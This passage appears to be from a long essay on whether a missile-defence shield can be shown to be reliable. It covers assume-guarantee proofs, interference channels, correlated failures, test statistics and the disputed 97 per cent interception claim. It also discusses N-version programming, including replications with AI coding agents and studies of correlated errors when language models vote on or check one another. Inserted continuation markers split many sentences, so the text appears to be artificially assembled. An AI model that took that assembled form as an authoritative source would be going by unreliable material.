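For example, two battle stations might sit above the same launch area, with an agreed line down the middle. The guarantee G is that no missile ever receives shots from both stations. The assumption A is that station 2 never fires at a missile west of the line. Engineers prove that station 1 fires only to the west, so G holds as long as A does. They then prove that station 2 fires only to the east, whatever station 1 does. The rule lets them conclude that G holds for the pair, though nobody has run the two stations together. The panel wanted this kind of inference, with the assumptions written down.

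The stations have to place the dividing line identically, but their measurements contain errors. If each station leaves a safety margin on its own side, they may all fail to fire at a missile that rises near the line.

Circular assumptions need more care. Suppose each station holds its fire on a doubtful object until the other has confirmed that it is a missile. Station 1 will confirm if station 2 does, and station 2 will confirm if station 1 does. Both statements are true, but someone who used each to prove the other's assumption would wrongly conclude that both stations will confirm. Each will wait for the other until the missile has gone.

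Some circular arguments are sound. Suppose each station stays on its own side of the line as long as the other has done so up to that moment. Let G₁(t) mean that station 1 has kept to its side through step t, and G₂(t) the same for station 2. Engineers prove three things:

- G₁(0) and G₂(0) are true.
- G₂(t) implies G₁(t + 1).
- G₁(t) implies G₂(t + 1).

Neither station can be the first to cross, so by induction both keep to their sides for ever. The argument needs a definite starting point and a delay between one station's action and the other's response. It works for promises that something will never happen, because a breach would have to occur at some particular step. It fails for the two waiting stations because a promise that something will eventually happen can be broken without any such step.

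The simplest precaution is to avoid circular dependencies. Parnas recommended in 1972 that the "uses" relation between programs form a hierarchy, so that no program depends on itself through a chain of others. A shield cannot follow this advice everywhere, because two satellites that combine their sightings depend on each other by design.

An assumption that nobody checks can be fatal even when both sides are competent. In April 1994, two American F-15 fighters shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters in clear weather over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. The fighter pilots checked for a radio code that friendly aircraft had to transmit inside the no-fly zone. The helicopter crews were transmitting the code used outside it, apparently unaware that the codes differed. Perrow cites the case as an example of many small mistakes combining, and notes that it was one sortie in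 more than a thousand. An exercise with only a few flights would probably have ended without an accident.

### Channels that no interface lists

In the assume-guarantee rule, the symbol ∥ covers only the interactions that engineers have put into their model, and this limit matters a great deal for premise 2. If two satellites also affect each other in some other way, the conclusion can be false even if the proof has no errors.

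Loosely coupled parts can still share the radio spectrum. In 2011, American tests showed that the company LightSquared's planned mobile broadband network would overwhelm many GPS receivers. LightSquared's transmitters used a neighbouring band and exchanged no messages with GPS, but the receivers were sensitive enough to pick up their signals. The regulator moved to block the network the following year. When engineers test a battle group alone, it faces little of the interference it will face when forty other groups are transmitting and an enemy is jamming.

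Debris from one object can affect others that have no other connection to it. When Russia destroyed one of its old satellites in November 2021, it created more than 1,500 fragments large enough to track, and the crew of the International Space Station, including two Russians, had to shelter in their capsules. A shield that destroys targets by collision would create debris each time it hit one. Most fragments of a missile on its way to a target would soon fall back to Earth, but until then they could hit other satellites or clutter their sensors' view.

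Identical software links machines that are otherwise separate. In February 2007, a flight of American F-22 fighters on its way from Hawaii to Japan crossed the International Date Line, and the aircraft lost their navigation and much of their communications. The pilots followed their tanker aircraft back to Hawaii. This was a common-cause failure, in which every aircraft had the same software error and met the condition that triggered it, without any fault spreading between them. The Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* (1989) overlooked this possibility when it argued that if one small part of a decentralised shield failed, the computers elsewhere would be unaffected. Its main example was Brilliant Pebbles, a proposal for thousands of small interceptor satellites that would work almost entirely on their own, but mass production would tend to give them all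 the same program. The possibility of a common-cause failure also undermines premise 3.

Loosely coupled parts can also share a chain of command, so one mistaken order can affect them all. In July 1942, the British Admiralty ordered the Arctic convoy PQ 17 to scatter, mistakenly believing that the German battleship *Tirpitz* was about to attack. The ships obeyed and sailed on separately, with very little coupling between them. German aircraft and submarines sank two dozen merchant ships. The panel had good reasons to keep the authority to release weapons in a single chain of command, but a mistaken order would reach every battle group, even if the groups were otherwise independent.

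Loosely coupled parts can also share a target and spoil each other's observations, as two British battlecruisers did at the Battle of the Dogger Bank in January 1915. The British admiral wanted each of his battlecruisers to engage the German ship opposite. The captain of HMS *Tiger* misunderstood and fired at the leading German ship, which HMS *Lion* was already attacking, so nobody fired at the second ship in the German line. *Tiger*'s gunners then mistook the splashes of *Lion*'s shells for their own and kept firing shells that landed well beyond the target. Missile defences have had similar trouble with sensors. The explosion of a nuclear-armed interceptor, such as Safeguard's, could leave a patch of sky that radar could not penetrate, and investigators suspected interference between neighbouring radars when Patriot batteries misidentified aircraft in 2003.

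Once engineers have noticed one of these channels, they can deal with it by allocating frequencies, keeping radars apart or writing a neighbour's transmissions into the interface. Running just two battle groups side by side would reveal some channels, which is a good argument for testing small configurations rather than single components. It is harder to know when every channel has been found, and no test of a single part can establish that.

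### What double shooting costs

The panel examined one of these channels, the shared target, and estimated that it would lead to 20 per cent extra shots. How plausible that figure is depends on how the satellites choose their targets.

The crudest method is to choose at random. Suppose n missiles are rising and the satellites fire m shots. The chance that a given shot goes to some other missile is 1 − 1/n, so the chance that all m shots leave a given missile alone is (1 − 1/n)^m, which is close to e^(−m/n) when n is large. If every shot destroys its target, the expected fraction of missiles destroyed is about

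1 − e^(−m/n).

If the satellites aim at random, a hundred shots at a hundred missiles destroy about 63 and leave 37 untouched. To destroy 95, they need about 300 shots, while a perfectly coordinated defence needs 95. Random aim then requires over 200 per cent more shots, an increase ten times the panel's figure.

Random aim comes close to the panel's figure when a defence tries to destroy only a small share of the missiles or has poor weapons, and neither situation is encouraging. In the first case, destroying 31 missiles out of 100 takes about 37 randomly aimed shots. In the second, suppose each shot has a 30 per cent chance of success and nobody can see the results in time. A perfectly coordinated defence must then fire more than eight shots at each missile to destroy 95 per cent of them, and random aim takes about ten, or 18 per cent more.

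A defence that has accurate weapons and is meant to destroy a high proportion of missiles needs a better way to allocate shots than chance. It could watch for hits between salvos. If the satellites fire one shot for each surviving missile, wait for the results and fire again, three salvos destroy 95 of every 100 missiles with about 150 shots. Smaller salvos waste fewer shots. With one shot for every four survivors, twelve salvos destroy the same number with about 107 shots, 13 per cent above the minimum. But an interceptor that takes 250 seconds to cover 2,000 kilometres leaves no time for twelve salvos in a boost phase of a few minutes. The Eastport Study Group listed the delay in learning whether a shot has worked as a disadvantage of interceptors compared with lasers, and it expected interceptors to come first.

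Dividing the targets by position is more practical. If each satellite fires at the nearest missile and the launches are well spread out, different satellites will mostly choose different targets without communicating. If the missiles rise close together, the same rule can do worse than choosing targets at random. Ten satellites approaching from the same side might all choose the leading missile and destroy only that one, whereas ten random shots at ten missiles would destroy six or seven on average. The designers could number the missiles from north to south and assign one number to each satellite, but this works only if every satellite sees the same missiles in the same order, which brings back the shared state that the panel wanted to remove.

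The panel's 20 per cent may well be right for the cases it simulated. But the figure depends on the rule, the launch pattern and the weapons, so it does not apply to uncoordinated defences in general. The Heritage Foundation treated it as a general figure in 1989, when it wrote that even a completely decentralised defence would need only 20 per cent more weapons.

### Tested on one mix, used on another

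Parts also affect one another through their ordinary, listed interfaces, by changing the inputs that other parts receive. An operational profile is the range of inputs and conditions a system meets in use, and how often each occurs. A component's developer has to test it on some profile, but once the component is in a larger system, the other parts determine what it receives. Hamlet, Mason and Woit, in *Theory of System Reliability Based on Components*, call this the fundamental problem of measuring a component's quality statistically.

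Invented numbers for a two-layer missile defence show how much this can matter. Suppose 1,000 warheads are coming, 900 plain and 100 able to manoeuvre. In tests, the first layer stops 90 per cent of plain warheads and 20 per cent of manoeuvring ones, while the second stops 90 per cent and 40 per cent. On the original mix, the second layer therefore scores 85 per cent. But the first layer lets through 90 plain warheads and 80 manoeuvring ones, and the second stops only 66 per cent of these. An engineer who relied on the score of 85 per cent would expect about 26 warheads to get through, but 57 do, even though both layers work just as they did in tests.

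Hamlet and colleagues propose that developers stop publishing one reliability figure per component. They should instead divide the possible inputs into classes and measure the failure rate in each. If f₁, f₂ and so on are the failure rates, and h₁, h₂ and so on are the proportions of inputs that will come from each class, the component's reliability R is

R = h₁(1 − f₁) + h₂(1 − f₂) + … + hₙ(1 − fₙ).

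The developer measures the failure rates once, and each buyer supplies the proportions. To find the proportions for the next component, the buyer runs the first one on a sample from each class and counts how many of its outputs fall into each class. The buyer can work through a whole design this way before building it.

Their example has two small programs in sequence. Program A takes a whole number x and computes the square root of the distance between x and 13, and B works on the result. B fails on 10 per cent of inputs that are zero or negative, on 2 per cent of those above 100, and on none in between. B would succeed about 94 per cent of the time if its inputs were spread evenly over the whole numbers it accepts, from −65,535 to 65,535. But a square root is never negative, so B receives almost none of the inputs it fails on most often, and it succeeds about 98.5 per cent of the time.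 The two programs together succeed about 98 per cent of the time. The published figure for the pair is 88 per cent, because one line of the calculation uses a failure rate of 1 where the text gives 0.

The method assumes that inputs are spread evenly within each class, because users can seldom describe their needs in finer detail. The same example casts doubt on this assumption. B's top class runs from 101 to 65,535, so a failure rate of 2 per cent means about 1,300 bad inputs. A never produces a number above 256. B therefore never fails in this system if all the bad inputs are above 256, but it fails three times in four if every number from 101 to 256 is bad. Both cases fit the published failure rates. Narrower classes would help, but each one needs its own tests.

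The theory also requires that someone be able to judge whether each output is correct, and Hamlet and colleagues assume a formal specification for this. Each component must hand over its result and finish, without relying on the next one to work properly. If A gives wrong answers, it also gives B the wrong mix of inputs, so their failures are no longer independent. Loops require repeated calculation. The theory treats a component as a function of its current input, but a tracking program keeps a record of every missile, and its next output depends on all the data it has received in the battle so far.

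For a shield, the list of classes is the hardest requirement to meet. In the example of the two layers, engineers could correct the forecast because they had measured both kinds of warhead. They would have no failure rate for a kind that the enemy had kept secret. The theory also does not cover redundant components, which are supposed to take over from one another. Hamlet and colleagues note that such components have tended to fail on the same inputs in experiments, and they call this the most important unsolved problem in high-reliability computing.

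## Independent failures and the arithmetic of test results

A missile shield relies on redundancy at every level. If one interceptor misses, another may hit, and if one battle group breaks down, its neighbours can do some of its work. How much this redundancy helps depends on whether the parts fail independently, as premise 3 states. To calculate the benefit, engineers also need to know how often a single part works, and a short series of tests can't establish that with much certainty.

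### What a series of tests can establish

The Eastport Study Group expected missiles that had scored 16 hits in 20 tests to score about 800 in 1,000. Eighty per cent is the best single guess from this record, but a missile with a true hit rate of only 60 per cent would do at least as well about one time in twenty. Statisticians express this uncertainty with a 95 per cent confidence interval, calculated by a method whose intervals contain the true rate at least 95 times in 100. For 16 hits in 20, the interval runs from about 56 to 94 per cent, so a force of 1,000 might score anywhere from about 560 to 940 hits.

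Very little of this spread comes from chance variation in how many missiles hit. If the true hit rate were exactly 80 per cent and the missiles failed independently, the standard deviation of the total would be √(1,000 × 0.8 × 0.2), or about 13 hits, so the force would almost always score between 760 and 840. The rest of the uncertainty comes from having flown only 20 tests. Buying more missiles cannot reduce it, because they all have the same unknown hit rate.

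The calculation is simpler for a part that has never failed. A part with reliability r passes n independent tests with probability rⁿ. To be 95 per cent confident that the reliability is at least r, engineers need enough tests to bring rⁿ down to 0.05, since any worse part would then pass them all less than one time in twenty. This gives

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln r.

| Reliability to establish | Tests needed, with no failures |
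|---|---|
| 95 per cent | 59 |
| 99 per cent | 299 |
| 99.9 per cent | 2,995 |

If no test fails, the number of tests needed to show with 95 per cent confidence that a system's failure rate is below a given level is roughly three divided by that level. Showing 95 per cent reliability therefore takes 59 tests if none fails, and 93 if one does. By October 2017, the United States had flown 18 intercept tests of its defence against long-range missiles.

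Testing cannot, in practice, establish that software has a very low failure rate. Ricky Butler and George Finelli, two NASA researchers, argued this in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). Civil aviation usually limits catastrophic failures to one in a billion hours of flight. By the rule of three, testers would have to run the software for three billion hours without a failure to show that it meets this limit, which would take about 340,000 years on one computer or 34 years on ten thousand. Butler and Finelli also found that extrapolating from the falling failure rate as programmers repair a program would require an impractical amount of testing.

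Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. If someone starts with no opinion about a program's failure rate and then sees it run for a thousand hours without failing, they should give it only about an even chance of running for another thousand without failing. Likewise, they should give a part that has passed 20 tests about an even chance of passing all of the next 20. Someone with good reasons to trust the design could be more optimistic, but those reasons have to come from something other than the tests.

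A shield does not have to meet the aviation standard, because it may fight only once. But to show directly that it would avoid catastrophic failure in even 99 battles out of 100, its owners would have to stage 299 realistic battles with the whole shield, and they cannot stage one. American policy in 2010 called for "fly before you buy". The Federation of American Scientists' *The Fallacy of Proven and Adaptable Defenses* argues that even extensive field testing cannot make a defence against nuclear weapons trustworthy, because a single bomb does so much damage. The panel's alternative was to test the parts and calculate the rest.

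### Chains and spares

Suppose a system works only if all 1,000 of its parts work, and each does so with probability 0.999. If the parts fail independently, the whole system works with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37. For it to work 99 times in 100, each part would need a reliability of 0.99999. To establish that, engineers would have to test each kind of part about 300,000 times without a failure.

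Most satellites in the panel's shield would be backups for one another, which makes the calculated chance of failure much lower. If either of two satellites can do a job and each fails one time in a hundred, both would fail only one time in ten thousand, provided their failures are independent.

An engineer who overlooks shared failures will underestimate the reliability of a chain and overestimate that of spares. If the 1,000 parts of the chain always failed together, the chain would fail only one time in 1,000, whereas a second satellite that always failed with the first would provide no backup. A shield contains both chains and spares, since each shot depends on a chain of detection, tracking and aiming, and the shots are spares for one another.

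In a force whose effects simply add up, shared failures leave the average alone and widen the spread. If every pair of parts has a correlation ρ between its failures, the variance of the number that work is

np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ],

where n is the number of parts and p is the reliability of each. For 1,000 missiles with a known hit rate of 80 per cent, the standard deviation is 13 hits when ρ is zero. It rises to 42 when ρ is 0.01 and to 127 when ρ is 0.1. Nobody could detect a correlation of 0.01 in 20 test flights, yet it would more than triple the spread.

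### Four shots at one warhead

Suppose each interceptor has a 56 per cent chance of destroying a warhead, and the defence fires four at it. If the shots fail independently, they all miss with probability 0.44⁴, or about 4 per cent, so the defence succeeds about 96 per cent of the time.

Now suppose that in one engagement in ten a shared fault defeats every shot. To keep the average at 56 per cent, each shot must succeed about 62 per cent of the time in the other nine engagements. The defence as a whole then succeeds with probability

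0.9 × (1 − 0.378⁴) ≈ 0.88.

The warhead gets through about three times as often as before, although each interceptor is as good as it was. Firing more of them soon stops helping:

| Shots | Success if failures are independent | Success with the shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 56% |
| 2 | 81% | 77% |
| 4 | 96% | 88% |
| 8 | 99.9% | 90% |

Tests that fire one interceptor at a time cannot distinguish these two defences by their scores, because both would hit in 56 per cent of tests and their misses would look equally random. To find the difference, engineers would have to work out why individual shots missed or fire several interceptors at the same target. The United States first fired two of these long-range interceptors at one target in March 2019. Engineers would need 29 such salvos for a 95 per cent chance of seeing, at least once, a fault that occurs in one salvo in ten, assuming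 the test conditions can trigger it.

American interceptors have had faults of this kind. The Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD), the American system for stopping long-range missiles, has interceptors in Alaska and California. In *Comments on the Ground-Based Midcourse Missile Defense Test Record* (2014), Laura Grego, then a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaigning group, describes two faults common to many of these interceptors.

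One fault was in a new model of kill vehicle, the part that separates from the rocket and steers into the target. Its thrusters vibrated so much that they upset its guidance system. The model's first test, in January 2010, did not reveal this, apparently because somebody had left out a small locking wire during manufacture and the flight failed for that reason first. Engineers discovered the design fault only when they repeated the test. The other fault, in the battery, appeared in a test in the summer of 2013 under more demanding conditions than before, and the Missile Defense Agency said it would fix every interceptor.

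The missing wire also shows why a simple count of hits and misses can mislead. The flight counted as a test of the interceptor, but it provided no evidence about whether the guidance would survive the vibrations. Components that operate later in a flight may have been tested fewer times than those that operate earlier.

### The 97 per cent claim

In October 2017, President Donald Trump told Fox News that the United States had missiles that could "knock out a missile in the air 97 percent of the time", and that two of them would be sure to do it. Officials had made similar claims before. *Hyping US Missile Defense Capabilities Could Have Grave Consequences* (Negin, 2017) lists a Pentagon official's 2003 estimate of about 90 per cent for GMD and a 2010 claim by the head of the Missile Defense Agency that the chance of stopping an Iranian missile aimed at New York was "well over in the high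 90s".

Panda and Narang (2017), in *Deadly Overconfidence*, trace the 97 per cent figure to a calculation for four interceptors. If each has a 57 per cent chance of success, the probability that at least one hits is 1 − 0.43⁴, or 97 per cent. They think Trump heard this figure in a briefing and took it for the accuracy of a single interceptor. The mistake matters because two such interceptors have only an 82 per cent chance of at least one hit, which leaves an 18 per cent chance that both miss. They fear that a president who believed the higher figure might be tempted to attack North Korea and rely on GMD to stop any missiles that survived.

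Panda and Narang's calculation for four interceptors used a single-shot rate based on 10 hits in 18 tests, and they noted that a shared design fault would lower the result. Grego (2017), in *No, Missile Defense Will Not Work 97% of the Time*, counts nine hits, because in one test the interceptor struck the target a glancing blow without destroying it. GMD had succeeded in only four of ten tests since the Pentagon declared it operational in 2004. At a hit rate of 40 to 50 per cent, a warhead has a 6 to 13 per cent chance of surviving four shots. If North Korea fired five missiles, the chance that at least one would get through rises to between 28 and 50 per cent. Grego called this a best case, since it assumes uncorrelated failures, simple conditions and no successful decoys. Scientific American's *We Can’t Count on Missile Defense to Defeat Incoming Nukes*, a later analysis of all 19 tests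 to that date, also found no basis for expecting each interceptor to succeed more than about 50 per cent of the time.

The small number of tests matters more than the disputed hit. Ten hits in 18 tests give a 95 per cent interval of about 31 to 78 per cent for the chance that one interceptor hits. With four shots, the chance of at least one hit becomes 77 to 99.8 per cent. The 97 per cent figure is one point in that wide range, and the range itself assumes that the shots fail independently, which the two faults in the kill vehicles had already cast into doubt.

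### When every shot depends on the same track

All the interceptors fired at a warhead rely on the defence to detect and track it. If the defence never finds the warhead, or mistakes it for a decoy, it makes no difference how many interceptors are available. Wilkening (1999), in *A Simple Model for Calculating Ballistic Missile Defense Effectiveness*, gives this common step its own term. The chance K of destroying one warhead is

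K = P(track) × [1 − (1 − k)ⁿ],

where k is the chance that one shot succeeds once the defence has a good track, and n is the number of shots. P(track) covers detection, tracking, telling warheads from decoys, and passing the track to the interceptors. Adding shots brings the bracket closer to 1, so K can approach P(track) but never exceed it.

The chance of stopping all of W warheads is then K raised to the power W. Wilkening considers an attack by ten warheads and asks for an 80 per cent chance of stopping every one. K must be at least 0.8^(1/10), or 0.978, so the defence cannot meet the goal if P(track) is below 0.978, even with perfect interceptors. With P(track) at 0.985 and four shots at each warhead, the interceptors need a single-shot success rate of about 70 per cent. Wilkening thought that good sensors might achieve a P(track) above 0.95 and perhaps above 0.99 against simple threats,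 so reaching 0.978 was plausible but far from certain. Engineers would need about 135 tracking tests without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that P(track) is at least 0.978.

A second layer with its own sensors can raise this ceiling. If each of two layers stops 97 per cent of warheads and they fail independently, together they stop 99.9 per cent, which gives a 90 per cent chance of stopping all of 100 warheads. But if one warhead in a hundred defeats both layers for some shared reason, that chance falls to about a third. In Wilkening's example, a regional defence facing 100 warheads needs only an even chance of stopping them all, but shared errors between the layers must still stay below about 0.1 per cent. Showing this by tests alone would take about 3,000 attempts without a shared failure. Wilkening noted that there were few ways to test for such failures under realistic wartime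 conditions.

The model also treats tracking failures as independent from one warhead to the next. That is reasonable if an awkward viewing angle causes them, but a broken radar could lose every warhead at once. Panda and Narang's example of eleven North Korean missiles shows the difference. If the United States fires all 44 of its interceptors, four at each missile, and every shot is independent, it has a 66 per cent chance of stopping them all. If the one-in-ten fault from the salvo example is included and strikes each engagement separately, the chance of stopping all eleven falls to 25 per cent. If the fault strikes either the whole attack or none of it, the chance rises to 72 per cent, but one time in ten all eleven missiles get through.

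The probability of a perfect defence can therefore improve while the risk of a complete collapse, which matters most for trustworthiness, gets much worse.

Panda and Narang also estimate that the chance of stopping every missile would fall to about a half in an attack with eighteen missiles. That figure is based on firing four interceptors at each missile, which would take 72. With only 44 interceptors shared among the eighteen missiles, the chance is about 6 per cent.

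### Twenty-seven programs for the same job

Engineers worried about shared hardware can buy it from different manufacturers. In the 1970s, Algirdas Avizienis and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), proposed a similar approach for software, called N-version programming. Several people or teams write a program from the same specification without consulting one another, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. If the programmers' mistakes are independent, two of three programs will rarely be wrong at the same time. The panel hoped for the same independence when it suggested that several companies should build the satellites.

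In 1986, John Knight of the University of Virginia and Nancy Leveson of the University of California, Irvine, published the best-known test of this idea, using a small missile-defence problem. Each program received a set of radar points and other data, checked 15 mostly geometric conditions, and decided whether to launch an interceptor. It had to produce 241 true-or-false answers, and the experimenters counted any wrong answer as a failure.

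Twenty-seven advanced students at the two universities each wrote a version and tested it. The experimenters accepted a program only if it passed 200 further test cases, then ran all 27 on the same million inputs. They drew these inputs at random from what people at Boeing considered a realistic operational profile, according to Knight and Leveson's *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Six programs never failed. The average program failed on about 700 of the million inputs, and the worst failed on fewer than 10,000.

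To test for independence, Knight and Leveson worked out how often two or more programs should fail on the same input by chance. If program i fails with probability pᵢ, independence implies that

- no program fails with probability P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇);
- exactly one fails with probability P₁, the sum over all the programs of the chance that this one fails and the rest succeed;
- two or more fail with probability Pₘ = 1 − P₀ − P₁.

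Multiplying Pₘ by a million gives the expected number of coincident failures, about 126. The programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. The difference was about 100 standard deviations, and 2.6 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99 per cent level.

Redundancy still helped. When Knight and Leveson combined the programs in groups of three and took the majority answer, the average failure rate fell from about 700 in a million to 40. If the programs had failed independently, it would have fallen to roughly one in a million. Someone who tested the programs separately and multiplied their failure rates would have correctly predicted that voting would help, but underestimated the remaining failure rate by a factor of about forty.

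### The dispute over the experiment

Avizienis and several of his former students argued that the result reflected careless programming. They said the problem was too small, the student programmers had followed no proper development method, and 200 test cases were far too few. They expected a more disciplined process to remove most of the faults before anyone used the programs. One of the former students also objected to the way Knight and Leveson counted failures, because a voting system gives a wrong answer only if a majority of the programs make similar mistakes. If three programs all fail in different ways, the computer can at least detect that they disagree.

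Knight and Leveson replied that the 200 cases were only an entrance test for the experiment, and that their programs had failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments that published failure rates. In a later UCLA study, which the critics cited as evidence for independence, researchers had counted identical faults in the code without testing whether the programs failed on the same inputs. Such a count could miss shared failures, because Knight and Leveson had found that seemingly unrelated faults, sometimes in different parts of two programs, could cause failures on the same input. They answered the objection about voting by pointing out that if producing no answer counted as success, anyone could make a program perfectly reliable by having it stop every time. A defence system whose computers stop because they disagree has also failed.

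The complaint about scale is fair, but it applied to both sides. Knight and Leveson's programs averaged 554 lines, and the UCLA program in the same language had 1,288. Neither resembled battle-management software. The complaint about method is weaker. The UCLA specification ran to 64 pages and prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the programmers less room to differ. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics also rejected independence after analysing 20 programs from another experiment. Knight and Leveson had claimed only that independence failed for their problem, and nobody has overturned that result.

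### Why separate programmers fail together

The students had not copied from one another, and the programs that failed together included versions from universities 3,000 miles apart. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had already given an explanation in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors* (1985). Some inputs are harder to handle than others, and an input that is hard for one programmer is usually hard for another.

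Imagine all the programs that competent people might write from one specification, and choose one at random. Let θ(x) be the chance that it fails on input x. If two people write their programs separately, the chance that both fail on x is θ(x)². Averaged over all the inputs that arise in use, this becomes

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ),

where E means the average and Var the variance. The first term on the right is the rate that independence predicts. The variance is never negative, so two programs fail together at least as often as independence predicts, and more often unless every input is equally hard.

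The effect can be large. Suppose 99 per cent of inputs cause no trouble, and one programmer in ten gets the remaining 1 per cent wrong. An average program then fails once in a thousand inputs. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together once in a million inputs, but here they do so once in ten thousand.

The same equation applies to hardware. In the salvo example, θ is the chance that an interceptor misses under particular conditions. In a tenth of engagements θ is 1, and in the rest it is 0.38. This can happen without any manufacturing defect, since a tumbling warhead could be equally hard for every interceptor to hit.

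In 1989, Littlewood and Douglas Miller showed that deliberate diversity could do better. *Conceptual Modeling of Coincident Failures in Multiversion Software* considers two programs written by different methods, A and B, each with its own pattern of hard inputs. They fail together at an average rate of

E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance measures whether the inputs that are hard for one method are also hard for the other. Unlike the variance, it can be negative. If method A has trouble only with one small group of inputs and method B only with a separate group, the two programs never fail on the same input, whereas independent programs sometimes would.

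For a shield, this suggests using different sensors and different ways of recognising a warhead, rather than hiring five companies to write the same algorithm. An infrared sensor and a radar should have different weaknesses. But the covariance depends on which inputs the system receives, and in a battle the enemy chooses many of them. An enemy who knows about both sensors will look for a decoy that fools both.

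Butler and Finelli also pointed out that multiplying failure rates does not remove the need for long tests. Suppose engineers have shown that each of two programs fails once in 100,000 hours, and want to multiply the rates to claim one joint failure in ten billion hours. They first have to show that the programs do not fail together more often than that, which would take about as many hours of testing as demonstrating the final figure directly. Using diverse programs can make a system more reliable than its tests can prove.

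### AI programmers

AI coding agents have made it easy to produce separate versions of a program. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with agents in place of students. They combined 23 language models, five coding tools and three programming languages to make 69 attempts at the same launch-interceptor problem. Forty-eight of the programs passed the 200-case entrance test and were then run on a million inputs.

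Twenty-seven of the programs, more than half, never failed. Two or more of the others failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if their failures had been independent. Eighty-one pairs of programs written in different languages failed on exactly the same inputs.

Most of these failures came from one mistake in geometry. Two of the conditions ask whether three radar points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. If the points lie almost in a line, the circle through them is very large, although a circle just wide enough for the outer two would hold all three. Such points are a good example of a hard input in Eckhardt and Lee's sense. The shortcut gives the right answer for many triangles, so a program that uses it can pass many tests.

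The entrance test had little chance of catching it. Many of these programs failed on 419 inputs in a million, and a program with that failure rate passes 200 random tests 92 per cent of the time. Even the worst program, which failed on 10,469 inputs in a million, had a 12 per cent chance of passing.

Ron and colleagues also took majority votes in every possible group of three programs. The average number of failures fell from 387 to 131 in a million, and 68 per cent of the groups never failed, compared with 56 per cent of single programs. They consider this strong evidence that majority voting is useful. But much of the gain came from outvoting one bad program, which alone accounts for more than half of all the failures. The other 47 average only 173. The vote was also wrong when two of the three programs shared the geometric mistake.

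Choosing the right supplier would have worked better than voting in this experiment. None of the 11 admitted programs from one coding tool, OpenAI's Codex, failed. But the experimenters could identify them only by comparing the programs with a trusted reference program on a million tests, and a shield's owners would have no such reference for battle.

Comparing how the programs looked would not have reliably shown whether they failed independently either, since programs in different languages failed identically. For this reason, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) separately measures how differently programs are written and whether they fail on the same inputs. It covers code that twelve language models wrote for 224 problems.

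### AI models that check one another

Designers of AI systems often ask several models the same question and take the majority answer, or have one model check another's work. As with interceptors, this raises the question of whether the models fail independently. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared the wrong answers of 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another. Two models choosing at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time, but many pairs agreed far more often. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had disclosed any link between them.

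More accurate models also tended to share more of their errors. One plausible reason is that they no longer make careless mistakes, so their remaining errors are on questions with a tempting wrong answer. If so, better models will make a group of checkers more accurate, but each additional checker will improve the group less.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how shared errors weaken a majority vote. The models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while the best single model scored 90.5 per cent. Fifteen models that were each right three times in four and erred independently would have reached about 98 per cent. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4 per cent of the questions, but the vote gave no way to tell which model was right.

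Some of those right answers may have been lucky guesses. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) measured how often all 67 models in a group were wrong on the same question. Any method that chooses one of the models' answers will fail on those questions. Their share was close to zero on multiple-choice tests, where some model is likely to pick the right option by luck, but it was higher when the models had to write their own answers. This difference appeared even when the same set of difficult science questions was used in both formats.

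The study also tried to predict this share from the correlations between pairs of models' errors. On the open-ended tasks, the prediction was too low by a factor of 2.5 to 8.3. The panel's proposal for diverse satellites has a similar weakness. Engineers could test all ten pairings of five designs, find that each pair seldom failed together, and still badly underestimate how often all five would fail at once.

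## When a small configuration proves something about every size

Premise 4 of the panel's argument is that a system behaves the same way however many parts it has or targets it faces. This is nearly true of the repetitive computer circuits that Parnas contrasted with software. The panel's shield, with its many similar battle groups, would have some of the same repetition, and the question is how much that helps.

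A favourable case is a circuit that adds binary numbers using a chain of identical cells, one for each digit. Each cell receives a digit from each number and a carry from the cell on its right, then produces one digit of the sum and a carry for the cell on its left. A cell has only eight possible combinations of inputs, so engineers can test them all. If each cell's outputs are right whenever its incoming carry is right, and the first carry is right, then by induction the whole sum is right, however long the chain. Eight tests of the cell's design therefore cover all of the roughly 18 billion billion possible pairs of 32-digit binary numbers.

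This conclusion requires the cells to repeat the same design and to affect one another only through the carry. The engineers also need the induction to extend the result from one cell to the whole chain. Even then, they have proved only that an adder of any length will eventually produce the right sum. In the simplest design, a carry may have to travel through every cell, so a longer adder takes longer to finish.

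### One question about infinitely many sizes

Computer scientists call the general question the parameterised verification problem. Given a program for one part, a rule for connecting n copies of it, and a property such as "no two parts ever fire at the same time", the problem is to determine whether the property holds for every n.

For a single value of n, a computer can often determine whether the property holds by model checking, which means exploring every state the system can reach. But the number of states grows very quickly as parts are added, and a hundred parts with ten states each have up to 10¹⁰⁰ combinations. No computer can check infinitely many sizes one at a time either. A far better tool would be a general procedure that takes the program and the property and determines whether the property holds for all sizes at once.

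Apt and Kozen (1986), in *Limits for automatic verification of finite-state concurrent systems*, proved that no procedure can determine, for every system design, whether it behaves correctly at every size. Computer scientists call such a problem undecidable. The proof relies on an older undecidable problem, the halting problem, which is to determine for every computer program whether it will eventually stop. The halting problem can be restated as a question about systems of every size, so a procedure that answered all such questions would also solve the halting problem.

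Esparza (2014), in *Keeping a Crowd Safe*, sketches a simple way of doing this with a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape divided into cells:

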